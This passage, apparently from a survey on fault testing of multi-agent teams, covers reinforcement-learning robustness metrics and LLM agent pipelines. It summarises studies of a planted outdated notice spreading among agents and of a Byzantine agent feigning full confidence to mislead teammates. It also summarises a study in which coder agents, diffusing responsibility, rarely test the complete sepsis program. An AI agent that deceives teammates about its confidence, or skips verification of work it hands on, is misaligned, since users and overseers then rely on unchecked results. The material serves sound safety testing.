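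It also assumes that the error starts with only one agent in each episode. If a faulty update changes all five policies at once, or all five share a network with the same weakness, the traceback will still end at one agent. The critic must be differentiable with respect to every agent's action. Its derivatives describe the effects of small changes, but replacing an action with the worst one can be a large change. The results also depend on the chosen thresholds and time windows, and calculating second derivatives takes extra computing time. Stage 2 needs every agent's actions and usually the full state, so it is better suited to analyzing recordings than to raising alarms during operation.

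### Language-model agents and trusted text

Liu et al. and Shefin et al. studied teams whose members learned together from the rewards of a common task. Weng and Lee's agents also learned together, but each for its own payoff. Developers usually assemble teams of language-model agents without joint training, by giving each finished model a written role, such as planner or reviewer, and letting the models exchange text. All the teams in the rest of this section were built this way. Their members have not adapted to one another's habits, so an error spreads mainly because one agent accepts what another has written.

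Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested three agents working in sequence. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor sees the proposal and solves the question, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tried eight arrangements of three commercial models on 673 questions about programming, logic and school exams. The planner's proposal was wrong in 0.8 to 40.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

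Barrak concludes that most uncorrected failures begin with the planner. But Barrak attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, and the executor might have answered a hard question incorrectly anyway. To measure how much the error spreads, an experimenter would have to give the executor the same question with and without the planner's wrong proposal.

The reported rates at which executors and critics corrected a previous mistake, 1.3 to 10 per cent, appear to be shares of all questions, including those with nothing to correct. If so, they understate how often these agents corrected a mistake when there was one. When GPT-4o was the planner on the exam questions, 213 of its 526 proposals were wrong, but only about 84 of the final answers were, so the later agents must have corrected at least 60 per cent of the wrong proposals. They rarely spoiled a correct answer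 (0.25 to 1.9 per cent of cases).

An error is harder to stop when no other agent has evidence against it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and tracked its spread in six common frameworks for building multi-agent teams. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In teams where a supervisor directs several workers, a false claim that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent of them.

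Xie and colleagues model the spread in much the same way as an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − product over j of (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where j runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. In each round, β is the chance that one convinced colleague passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. For teams in which everybody reads everybody, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent with two convinced colleagues then adopts the claim with a probability of about 60 per cent per round, and one with four convinced colleagues with about 84 per cent.

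If every agent reads k others, a rare error grows at first when βk is greater than δ. The general condition replaces k with the spectral radius of the network of links, which is zero for a one-way chain. A chain therefore never meets this condition, although a single error can still pass all the way down it.

An error that reaches only one agent can also do little harm. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six team structures on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. This is probably because agents with correct documents could contradict the misinformed one, which was impossible when all of them had read the same false statement. Xie and colleagues'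 agents probably couldn't correct the planted notice for a similar reason, since nothing in their task contradicted it.

Stated confidence is a poor basis for agents to decide how much to trust one another's answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists misstated confidence among the common faults of language models. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in teams of seven agents that exchanged answers to mathematics problems over six rounds. Four agents used a strong model and two used a weak one. The seventh was a Byzantine agent, meaning one that may behave or report arbitrarily. It sent answers from a weak model and always claimed complete confidence.

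When the agents relied on the confidence that senders reported, the strong members' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 41 and 50 per cent, depending on who could communicate with whom. The weak members improved, so the team was converging, but on answers much worse than those its best members started with. When each agent instead scored the messages itself and discarded up to three that scored below its own answer, the strong members' accuracy stayed between 77 and 80 per cent.

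A stronger model did not remove the problem. In a test on competition mathematics with four copies of GPT-5.6 and three Byzantine agents, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100 to 10 per cent when they relied on reported confidence, but only to 93 per cent when they scored the messages themselves. This protection depends on the receiver's judgement, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of Byzantine behaviour.

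An error can get through even when no agent sends a false message, because each agent leaves the checking to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager and eight coders build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

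The manager divided the work into eight modules, one for each coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a program written by a single agent using the same model. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour when working alone reliably predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

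Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed missed cases less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Controlling for testing, noticing and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 4 points. The language model that classified the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which weakens this evidence, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

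Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably solve the problem. A reviewer can rightly approve a module even though the complete program still sends sick patients home. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The written requirements alone helped somewhat in the sepsis task, but they hardly changed how often anyone tested the complete program. They seem to have made each coder more cautious within its own module.

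## Testing the team by making one agent fail

A developer who checks each agent separately, or tests the team only while everything works, can miss a failure of the whole team. The alternative is fault injection, in which the developer lets the trained team do its task, makes one agent fail on purpose, and measures what the team still achieves.

### A baseline and a threshold

The first measurement is nominal performance. Suppose three healthy drones photograph 94 per cent of a bridge on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between flights. The developer then has to decide what counts as a team task failure, and should do so before seeing any results with a fault. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two ways to derive a threshold θ from the healthy team's returns. One is

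θ = μ − kσ

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and k sets how bad an episode must be. With k = 2, a flight fails if it covers less than 86 per cent of the bridge. The other way is to take a low quantile, such as the return that only 5 per cent of healthy episodes fall below.

Gross and colleagues use the first threshold to describe a single team, because a distance from the team's own average is easy to interpret. They use the quantile to compare test methods across games with different scoring, because it gives every healthy team a failure rate of about 5 per cent. The rate is less exact when many episodes have the same return. In one game, ties at the threshold raised it to 8.6 per cent.

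Both thresholds measure how much worse a fault makes a team, not whether the team was good enough to begin with. With k = 2, the healthy teams that Gross and colleagues trained failed in at most 5.6 per cent of episodes. But no team can have more than 20 per cent of its episodes two standard deviations or more below its own mean (the general limit is 1/(1 + k²)), so even a hopeless team would have a fairly low failure rate. The formula also sets a lower threshold for erratic teams. If another team covers 90 per cent of the bridge on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, its threshold is 60 per cent, and a flight that covers 70 per cent passes. If the client needs 80 per cent of the bridge covered, the threshold should be 80 per cent.

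### Choosing the fault and the agent

A fault needs a type, a strength, an onset, a duration and a scope. The list of uncertainties supplies most of these.

| Choice | Example with three drones | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | One drone lands, flies at random or misreads its position | A drone that misleads the others may do more harm than a missing one |
| Strength | Position off by 0.5, 1 or 2 metres | Shows at what point the team starts to fail |
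| Onset | At take-off, halfway, or as two drones cross | The others may depend on the drone only at certain moments |
| Duration | Five seconds, or until the end of the flight | A team may survive a short fault but not a lasting one |
| Scope | One drone, or all three | Success with one scope doesn't imply success with the other |

It is easy to neglect when the failure begins, because a simulator makes it simple to vary the starting positions and leave the rest to chance. Gross and colleagues found that starting positions explained 7.0 per cent of the variation in reward in a two-agent version of cooperative navigation, and only 0.4 per cent in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, so most of what decided the outcome happened later.

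The fault should enter the simulation where it would arise in reality. Li and colleagues' published code adds sensor errors to observations before the agent receives them, and action errors to the agent's actions before they reach the environment. The trained policies are unchanged, and the healthy agents react to the fault's effects.

The developer then repeats the test with each agent in turn as the failed one, using the same starting states as in the healthy runs. For agent i, the failure rate over M episodes with returns G₁ to G_M is

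Fᵢ = (1/M) × sum over episodes m of [1 if Gₘ < θ, otherwise 0]

An explicit unsafe event can replace the threshold. In a traffic game, for example, Mguni and colleagues count every episode that contains a collision.

The report should include the average return as well as the failure rate, because the average can hide occasional failures. Suppose the team covers 88 per cent of the bridge on every flight when the west drone fails. When the east drone fails, it covers 94 per cent on nine flights out of ten and 34 per cent on the tenth. The average is 88 per cent in both cases, but if coverage below 86 per cent counts as a failure, the failure rate is zero in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. The report should also list the failure rate for each agent separately. If the rate is 2 per cent for four agents and 90 per cent for the fifth, the average of 19.6 per cent is far from the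 rate for any of them.

If malfunctions occur at random during the test, some episodes will have none. Mguni and colleagues therefore also report a win rate for only the episodes with at least one malfunction. A team that loses every time an agent malfunctions can still have an overall win rate of 90 per cent if malfunctions occur in one episode out of ten.

### Robustness and resilience

A fault that ends raises two questions: how well the team does while it lasts, and how well the team recovers afterwards. Li and colleagues note that research on multi-agent learning often uses "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, and they define a separate measure for each. If U is the uncertainty set and u is one disturbance from it, robustness is the expected return while the disturbance is active:

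J_robust(π) = E over u from U of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , with u active ]

For resilience, let s_u be a state in which the disturbance has left the team. The disturbance stops, a new episode begins from s_u, and the team continues undisturbed:

J_resilience(π) = E over u from U, and over s_u, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting from s_u without u ]

Here r₀ is the first reward after the disturbance ends. If a drone's battery dies for good, the disturbance lasts for the rest of the flight, so only the first formula applies.

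Both formulas give returns, so a team that was better to begin with may score higher even if it loses a larger share of its performance. To find the share a team keeps, the developer needs a zero point, such as the return of an untrained team, which Li and colleagues use when they compare training settings. Suppose two robots carrying a table earn 45 points when healthy, 30 with a fault, and −30 untrained. Training gained the team 75 points, and with the fault it keeps 60 of them, or 80 per cent.

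A team can be resilient without being robust, or the reverse, as Li and colleagues show with two pairs of simulated quadrotors. In one task, each quadrotor had to reach its own target. With a small, deliberately harmful error in their observations, both got near their targets but kept drifting off the exact spot. Once the error stopped, they flew to their targets without trouble, so this pair was resilient but not robust.

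In the other task, two quadrotors shared a target among obstacles. When the obstacles became larger and more numerous, the pair still arrived, with minor collisions, so it was fairly robust. The recovery test then started both quadrotors close to the target, with the obstacles back to normal. One accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and afterwards neither could settle. Training had normally started them further away, where the same acceleration would have been right. This pair was robust but not resilient. (The appendix that describes the two cases has their headings the wrong way round.)

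### How many runs are enough

Suppose the middle drone fails in 150 simulated flights and the team succeeds every time. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

With 95 per cent confidence, 150 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent. One failure in 150 runs raises that limit to about 3.1 per cent. For n runs without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n, so a developer needs about 3,000 failure-free runs to rule out a rate above one in a thousand.

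Testing more agents raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If each of ten agents causes a team failure in 2 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one of them completes 150 runs without a team failure is about 40 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten failure rates are below 2 per cent, the developer needs about 263 runs per agent with no team failures. Ranking the agents is even harder, because 150 runs per agent are too few to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent.

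The number of test flights grows quickly. Three drones, four faults, three onsets and two durations make 72 combinations, or 10,800 flights at 150 per combination. This is feasible in a fast simulator, but with more agents the developer has to choose which agents to test first.

The runs must also be independent and start from situations the team will face in use. Their results apply only to the trained team tested, because retraining with a different random seed may produce policies with different weak points.

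### A study of 82,620 tests

Li and colleagues tested teams on 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with quadrotors, three with traffic and three with voltage control. Episodes lasted from about 80 steps for the hands to about 1,600 for the quadrotors. The largest power network had 38 agents. The algorithms were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents that differ from one another.

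The 82,620 figure is the number of evaluations. According to the study, 3,060 teams were trained, using 34 variants of the training set-up on 18 tasks, with five random seeds for each combination. Each team went through 27 tests: one without disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card.

Most of the one-agent tests are milder than a complete breakdown. In most of the action tests, the affected agent departs from its policy on only a fifth of its steps. According to the appendix, the agent in one test follows a learned worst-case policy on every step, but the main text gives a fifth for that test too. The results are therefore stronger evidence about unreliable agents than about agents that stop working entirely.

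Li and colleagues first asked whether teams that cooperate well are also robust. Under mild disturbances, they were both robust and resilient, meaning that they recovered well. But this link weakened as disturbances reduced performance more. The decline was roughly linear, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. A high score without disturbances is therefore some evidence that a team can cope with slightly noisy sensors, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with a serious fault. Under large disturbances, robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other.

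The pattern was unclear for disturbed actions, where the corresponding correlation for robustness was only 0.37 and could have been due to chance. The correlation rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues left out MADDPG, which had performed unusually well with a single disturbed agent. They excluded it after seeing the results, so the higher correlation is only weak evidence for the pattern.

In general, MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were disturbed. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG gets used to wrong actions because it adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training. They attribute MAPPO and HAPPO's better results with disturbed observations to their centralised critic, but MADDPG has one too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

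Li and colleagues also examined whether a team that passes one kind of test will pass the others. Across all 13 disturbances, results correlated significantly less between observation, action and environment tests than within each group. Results with one agent disturbed also poorly predicted results with all agents disturbed at once.

Li and colleagues call these groups "uncorrelated", which is too strong, because a lower correlation is not zero. The statistics may also overstate the evidence. Thirteen tests form 78 pairs, but the reported figures for the first comparison imply 156 values, so the analysis probably counted every pair twice. Double counting would matter most for the difference between one agent and all agents, which was only modestly significant for robustness. Still, a developer who skips a test because the team passed a different one is assuming a link that this study did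 not find to be reliable.

### Training settings that change the result

Developers usually choose training settings for the best nominal score. Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time and found that in 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. In later tests, they combined the best settings for each task and estimated which ones still contributed.

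| Setting | What it does | Effect when changed alone | Effect in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | All agents use one network | Often hurts | Helps if the agents are alike |
| GAE (generalised advantage estimation) | Blends short-range and long-range estimates of how good an action was | Often hurts | Switching it off no longer helps |
| PopArt | Keeps rescaling the critic's targets to a steady range | Often hurts | Switching it off still helps |
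| Early stopping | Keeps the best saved version of the team instead of the last one | Helps | Helps |
| Faster critic | Lets the critic learn in larger steps than the actor | Helps | Helps |
| Leaky ReLU | Lets a network unit pass on a weak signal where the usual ReLU unit would pass on none | Helps | No longer helps |

The first three results surprised Li and colleagues because these settings are standard practice. They explain the parameter-sharing result by arguing that agents with different jobs need different policies, and that sharing a policy means assuming the others behave the same way. Sharing did help in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike, and in StarCraft. On a map with three marines, the average reward with MAPPO fell from 18.6 to 11.6 when the agents did not share parameters.

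The effects of GAE and PopArt also depend on the task. In a simulation where several agents each control part of a running body, switching off GAE reduced the reward from about 19,300 to 6,600, and switching off PopArt reduced it to about 8,900. Li and colleagues think GAE works there because rewards are frequent and predictable, and fails in tasks such as handling objects, where rewards vary much more.

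Part of the benefit of early stopping is guaranteed, because the rule saves the version with the highest sum of nominal performance, robustness and resilience, and that sum can't be lower than the last version's. On average, robustness improved by 13.6 per cent and the other two by less than 3 per cent each. The result is still useful because it means that robustness can keep changing after the nominal score has levelled off, which a developer who watches only the nominal score won't notice. To avoid inflating the final figure, the developer should choose the version using one set of test runs and report its performance on another.

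More exploration during training also helped MAPPO and HAPPO, but its effect on MADDPG varied by task. Giving later rewards less weight helped in tasks with short episodes.

With the best settings for each task, nominal performance rose by 52.6 per cent on average, robustness by 34.8 per cent and resilience by 60.3 per cent. These gains may be somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures that they report. Their test on ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, is a better check because ERNIE played no part in choosing the settings. The gains there were larger, at 89.4, 65.8 and 83.0 per cent respectively.

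Li and colleagues say their study's main limitation is that all three algorithms adjust the policy directly. They chose such algorithms because many of the tasks need continuous control, so the study doesn't cover QMIX and similar methods. They also describe their findings as general trends that may not hold in individual cases. The settings are therefore worth trying, but the developer has to repeat the fault tests after changing any of them.

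### MARLSafe, an earlier combined test

Three years earlier, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a team should pass several kinds of test before anyone considers it robust. Their framework, MARLSafe, has three tests. The state test slightly alters what the agents observe, and the action test gives one agent, the traitor, a worst-case policy. The reward test corrupts a tenth of the rewards during training, so it tests the learning process rather than a finished team.

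Guo and colleagues applied the tests to QMIX and MAPPO on two StarCraft maps. The maps were 2s3z, which Lin and colleagues had used, and 11m, where eleven marines fight eleven others. The table gives win rates in per cent, each over 32 battles.

| Map | Algorithm | Undisturbed | State test | Action test | Reward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100 | 65.6 | 0 | 0 |
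| 11m | QMIX | 100 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100 | 31.3 | 0 | 0 |

MAPPO's results on 2s3z show why one test is not enough. It still won two thirds of its battles with altered observations, but none with a traitor. In the reward test, the teams learned to run away from the enemy because the corruption had turned their largest rewards, for damaging and killing opponents, into penalties.

The 11m result also helps answer a question left open by Lin and colleagues' Stalker experiment, which is whether a team loses only because it is one fighter short. Guo and colleagues point out that in the original version of this map, ten trained marines beat eleven almost every time. A team of ten marines and a traitor almost always lost, so being outnumbered by one doesn't explain the defeat. The traitor may have misled its teammates, but they may also have relied on an eleventh marine because they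 had trained with one. To separate these effects, a tester could remove the eleventh marine from the same team without replacing it.

Each result comes from only 32 battles, so small differences mean little. On 11m, QMIX won two battles (6.3 per cent) and MAPPO won none, which Guo and colleagues read as a sign that QMIX is more robust to a traitor. But MAPPO's result is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 9 per cent.

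### How a test can mislead

A team's average reward can rise even as it fails more often. In a coin-collecting game, Gross and colleagues used a search program to find starting positions that would trouble a healthy team. The average reward was 10.7 per cent higher than with random starting positions, yet the failure rate rose from 8.6 to 15.3 per cent, because the selected episodes were more extreme in both directions. Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values before averaging across tasks. That is reasonable for comparing settings, but a developer deciding whether to approve a team needs to see the extremes.

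Testing with random faults can make a team look much safer than it is. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) simulated four vehicles merging on a motorway while one of them misread a neighbour's position and speed. A team trained with random errors earned an average reward of −0.14 when the test errors were also random, close to the 0.30 of an ordinary team without faults. The reward fell to −5.72 when a trained program chose the errors, although the size limit was the same and the program did not choose which vehicle was affected.

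The collision rate rose only from 12.9 to 13.3 per cent in that comparison. For a simpler MADDPG team it fell from 21.2 to 18.4 per cent, even though the reward dropped from −1.26 to −4.91. Shi and colleagues explain that some errors cause crashes, while others make vehicles brake unnecessarily and hold up those behind them. A tester who counted only collisions would have concluded that worst-case errors were safer than random ones for the MADDPG team.

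A test that adds small, equal noise to every agent may not reveal what happens when one agent fails. Suppose five drones each have a position error of 0.4 metres, or one has an error of 2 metres and the others have none. The total error is the same, but if two drones pass each other at a distance of 1.5 metres, only the second case can make them collide. Li and colleagues cite M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG trained to withstand small disturbances to all agents, which fails when a single agent is disturbed by a large amount.

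A test in the training simulator also shares that simulator's errors. Li and colleagues varied the simulator's parameters, for example by making obstacles up to 30 per cent larger or changing the top speed of vehicles. These variations cover errors in the chosen numbers, but not effects that the simulator leaves out. Some of the parameters, such as the penalty for a collision between quadrotors, change only the score, not how the quadrotors fly.

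A simulated fault may be simpler than a real one. In a simulator, a drone with a dead battery can vanish from one step to the next, whereas a real drone may first slow down, sink towards its neighbour and send its position late. The developer can include this slower breakdown as a separate fault, and repeat the most important tests in a second simulator or with a few real drones kept a safe distance apart.

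## Finding the agent and the situation that do most damage

A tester can try 72 combinations of drone, fault, onset and duration one by one, but cannot try every combination when many agents can fail together. There are 10 ways to choose one failed agent from a team of 10, but more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 from a team of 1,000.

Testing every possible group of agents is impractical even for much smaller teams. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated battles with 64 agents on a side. Such a team contains about 4.4 billion possible groups of eight. Training a worst-case policy for one group took about 1.4 hours, so training one for every group would take some 700,000 years on the same machine. A developer therefore needs a quick estimate of the damage to choose the few cases to test fully.

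### The critical agent at each step

A wrong action by one agent doesn't always hurt the team. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) therefore search at every step for the agent and action that would harm the team most.

The search for the most damaging agents and actions uses differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses over many generations. Each guess names one or more agents and an action for each. The search starts with 400 random guesses, combines old guesses to create new ones, and replaces an old guess if the new one has a lower estimated value for the team. This method is unnecessary for a single agent. On a StarCraft map with eight agents and 14 actions each, there are only 112 pairs of agent and action, so a computer could check them all. With four failed agents there are about 2.7 million combinations, and the search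 becomes useful.

How much damage the search does depends on how well it estimates the team's value after a bad action. QMIX and VDN learn their estimates on the assumption that every agent acts well. Zhou and Liu therefore let the trained team play with occasional random actions and trained a new network on the outcomes. On the map 3s5z (three Stalkers and five Zealots), a search using VDN's own estimates cut the VDN team's win rate from 84 to 42 per cent, and a search using the new network cut it to 6 per cent.

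Each choice was tested by slightly altering the chosen agent's observations to push it towards the harmful action. The table gives win rates in per cent over 32 battles, with one agent disturbed at each step. In the three middle columns, the disturbed agent was chosen at random.

| Map | Algorithm | Undisturbed | Random noise | Pushed off its preferred action | Pushed by a trained adversary | Agent and action found by search |
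|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m (eight marines) | QMIX | 97 | 100 | 90 | 77 | 84 |
| 8m | VDN | 100 | 100 | 68 | 87 | 68 |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 97 | 100 | 65 | 87 | 52 |
| 2s3z | VDN | 90 | 94 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
| 3s5z | QMIX | 90 | 94 | 65 | 65 | 32 |
| 3s5z | VDN | 84 | 74 | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| 3s6z | QMIX | 90 | 90 | 61 | 48 | 35 |

Random noise did little damage. The search did the most damage on the two largest mixed teams, 3s5z and 3s6z, and had no clear advantage on 8m. Zhou and Liu point out that all eight marines do the same job, so a randomly chosen one may well be critical too. The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from choosing the agent, because the search also chose the action.

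The chosen agent can also change at every step, so that the disturbance always hits the agent that matters most at that moment. But a failing battery stays with one drone, so to find the drone whose battery failure would do the most damage, the developer should disturb the same agent for the whole episode. With eight agents, this takes only eight sets of runs.

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with breakdowns that look more like random behaviour. Its method trains a second set of policies to choose, at each step, which agents should act at random. These policies are rewarded for randomising more agents, but they must keep the team's return close to normal, so an agent that they rarely randomise is important. In seven tasks, attacks on the agents that this method picked out were 14 to 289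 per cent more effective than attacks guided by three other methods.

The scores can be misleading when two agents can replace each other. The team can do without either one but not both, so the method may randomise one and rate the other as important, although the two are equally important.

### The most damaging group in a large team

The group of agents whose failure does the most damage doesn't always include the agent that does the most damage alone. Suppose a faulty drone jams every ground station within its range. Drone A reaches stations 1, 2, 3 and 4, drone B reaches 1, 2 and 5, and drone C reaches 3, 4 and 6. Drone A does the most damage alone, but the worst pair is B and C, which together jam all six stations. A paired with either of the others jams only five.

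This is a small case of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical amount of time. Li and colleagues prove that choosing the most damaging agents is NP-hard too. They rewrite any coverage problem as a team in which each failed agent disables certain parts of the task, so a fast, exact way of choosing agents would also solve every coverage problem.

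Choosing the group is only the upper level of their problem. At the lower level, the k chosen agents learn the joint behaviour that hurts the team most, while the others keep their trained policies:

min over groups K of k agents of [ min over worst-case policies π̂ for K of J(π̂, π) ]

The levels depend on each other, because nobody knows how harmful a group is until its members have learned to do harm. Li and colleagues avoid most of this training with a modified value function. Leaving out the distribution of the other agents, which V and Q also take as input, agent i's value satisfies

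V(s, ε, ξ) = E[ r + γ V(s′, ε, ξ) ] − (ε + ξ + εξ) × ‖Q(s)‖

The first part is the ordinary value of a healthy team. In the penalty, ε is how much control agent i has lost, from 0 (healthy) to 1 (completely failed), and ξ is the average of ε across the team. ‖Q(s)‖ is the overall size of agent i's action values, for instance the sum of their absolute values. If an agent's choice probabilities can change only by a limited amount, its expected value can fall by at most that amount times ‖Q(s)‖. Subtracting this maximum gives a pessimistic estimate of the value without having to find the policy that would cause the loss.

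Suppose one agent in a team of 100 fails completely. Its multiplier is 1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.02, and each healthy teammate's is 0.01. If ‖Q(s)‖ is the same for every agent, the 99 teammates' penalties add up to 0.99 times ‖Q(s)‖ per step, almost as much as the failed agent's penalty. The estimate therefore includes the harm to the teammates.

The penalty can also be much too large. If an agent has five actions that are each worth 10, ‖Q(s)‖ is 50, yet it makes no difference which one the agent chooses. The formula may therefore overrate agents in valuable positions. Li and colleagues prove that their shortcut still finds the worst group, but the derivation treats Q as fixed, and the true values change when agents fail. When they trained actual worst-case policies for various groups, however, the results correlated closely with the estimates (0.97 in the battle and 0.91 in a taxi task).

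Learning the value function takes 100 ordinary episodes of the healthy team and about an hour of computing. The developer can then reuse it for any group. The simpler version of the method calculates how far the team's average value would fall if each agent failed, adds the agent with the largest drop to the group, and repeats the calculation for the remaining agents. Choosing eight agents out of 64 this way takes 484 estimates and less than a second. But in the example above, this greedy rule would pick drone A first and miss the worst pair. The other version uses a selector trained by reinforcement learning, which also takes later choices into account.

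Li and colleagues compared both versions with five other ways of choosing agents. They used the battle, the taxi task and a rule-based model of a flock, with 50 to 400 agents. The better of the two versions beat all five alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks, and the learned selector beat the greedy rule in 10. The table gives the team's average return in the battle when an eighth or a quarter of its members followed worst-case policies. A lower return means the method chose a more damaging group.

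| Team size | Failed agents | Random group | Agents with most neighbours | Zhou and Liu's method | Greedy rule | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 298 | 305 | 301 | 288 | 282 |
| 64 | 16 | 97 | 94 | 86 | 72 | 78 |
| 144 | 18 | 731 | 693 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| 144 | 36 | 250 | 141 | 155 | 86 | 86 |

With eight failed agents out of 64, the choice hardly mattered, and the differences could be due to chance. The gains are clearer in the larger team. The taxi scores are harder to interpret because they unexpectedly rise as more taxis fail.

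The most vulnerable agents were in good positions. In the battle, they stood on the side facing the enemy, where they fought more often and earned more of the reward. In the taxi task, they started near the centre of the map, where most customers were. Having many neighbours was often a poor sign of vulnerability, because in the battle such agents stood in the middle of the crowd, away from the fighting. A failed fighter mainly affected teammates in its own row, and a failed taxi could block others on their way to the centre.

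These patterns come from the estimates, which may favour valuable positions anyway. They also describe positions more than individual agents, because all the agents share one value function. If two soldiers swapped positions at the start, the vulnerability would stay at the front. A developer should therefore protect the position, for example by placing a spare agent nearby, and not just give one agent better hardware.

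### Teams that fail with nothing disturbed

A team can also fail when every sensor, motor and policy works as it did in training. Two robots may head for the same landmark, each making a choice that would be right if the other went elsewhere. Gross and colleagues call this a coordination failure and look for starting positions that lead to one.

Their clue is disagreement about the future. Agents trained with QMIX-like methods or ordinary Q-learning estimate a value for each of their actions. Since all the agents share one reward, their best estimates should be roughly equal. Gross and colleagues add up the differences between every pair:

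D(s) = sum over pairs i, j of | max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ |

where max Qᵢ is agent i's estimate of the return if it takes its best action. In their example, one agent expects 100 and the other expects 20, so D is 80. A third agent that expected 60 would add two differences of 40 and raise D to 160.

What counts as a suspiciously large difference D varies between teams, so Gross and colleagues calculate D at the start of 25 ordinary episodes and set the threshold at the 90th percentile. If D exceeds the threshold at a new starting position, there is a Q-value gap, and they run the episode. Otherwise they skip it, which saves computation. Because 25 episodes are a small sample, the share of positions that passed the filter usually lay between 4 and 25 per cent, although the target was 10. A stricter filter at the 99th percentile would need a larger sample, because 25 episodes contain on average only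 0.25 cases above that level.

The filter works with any method of generating starting positions. Gross and colleagues tried it with random positions and with a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and slightly changes the two positions with the lowest rewards. The clearest result came from Speaker Listener, the cooperative communication game, when each agent had its own separately trained network. They counted an episode as a failure if its return was among the lowest 5 per cent of returns from random positions. Each method was limited to 25,000 positions.

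| Method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random positions with gap filter | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with gap filter | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

The genetic search with the filter found almost as many failures as random testing and used less than a fifth of the episodes. If episodes are easy to run, the genetic search alone is the better choice because it found more than twice as many failures in total.

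It is less certain that these were failures of coordination. The speaker observes only which landmark is the target, so it can't tell how far the listener has to travel. A listener that starts far from every landmark may rightly expect a lower return than the speaker does. A difficult start could therefore produce the gap even if neither agent had misunderstood the other.

The team was also weak to begin with. Gross and colleagues report that the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in 99.2 per cent of failures, but also in 64.4 per cent of the other episodes. That makes about 66 per cent overall, about the same as the 67 per cent expected if the listener ignored the speaker and picked one of the three landmarks at random.

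### Failures without a gap

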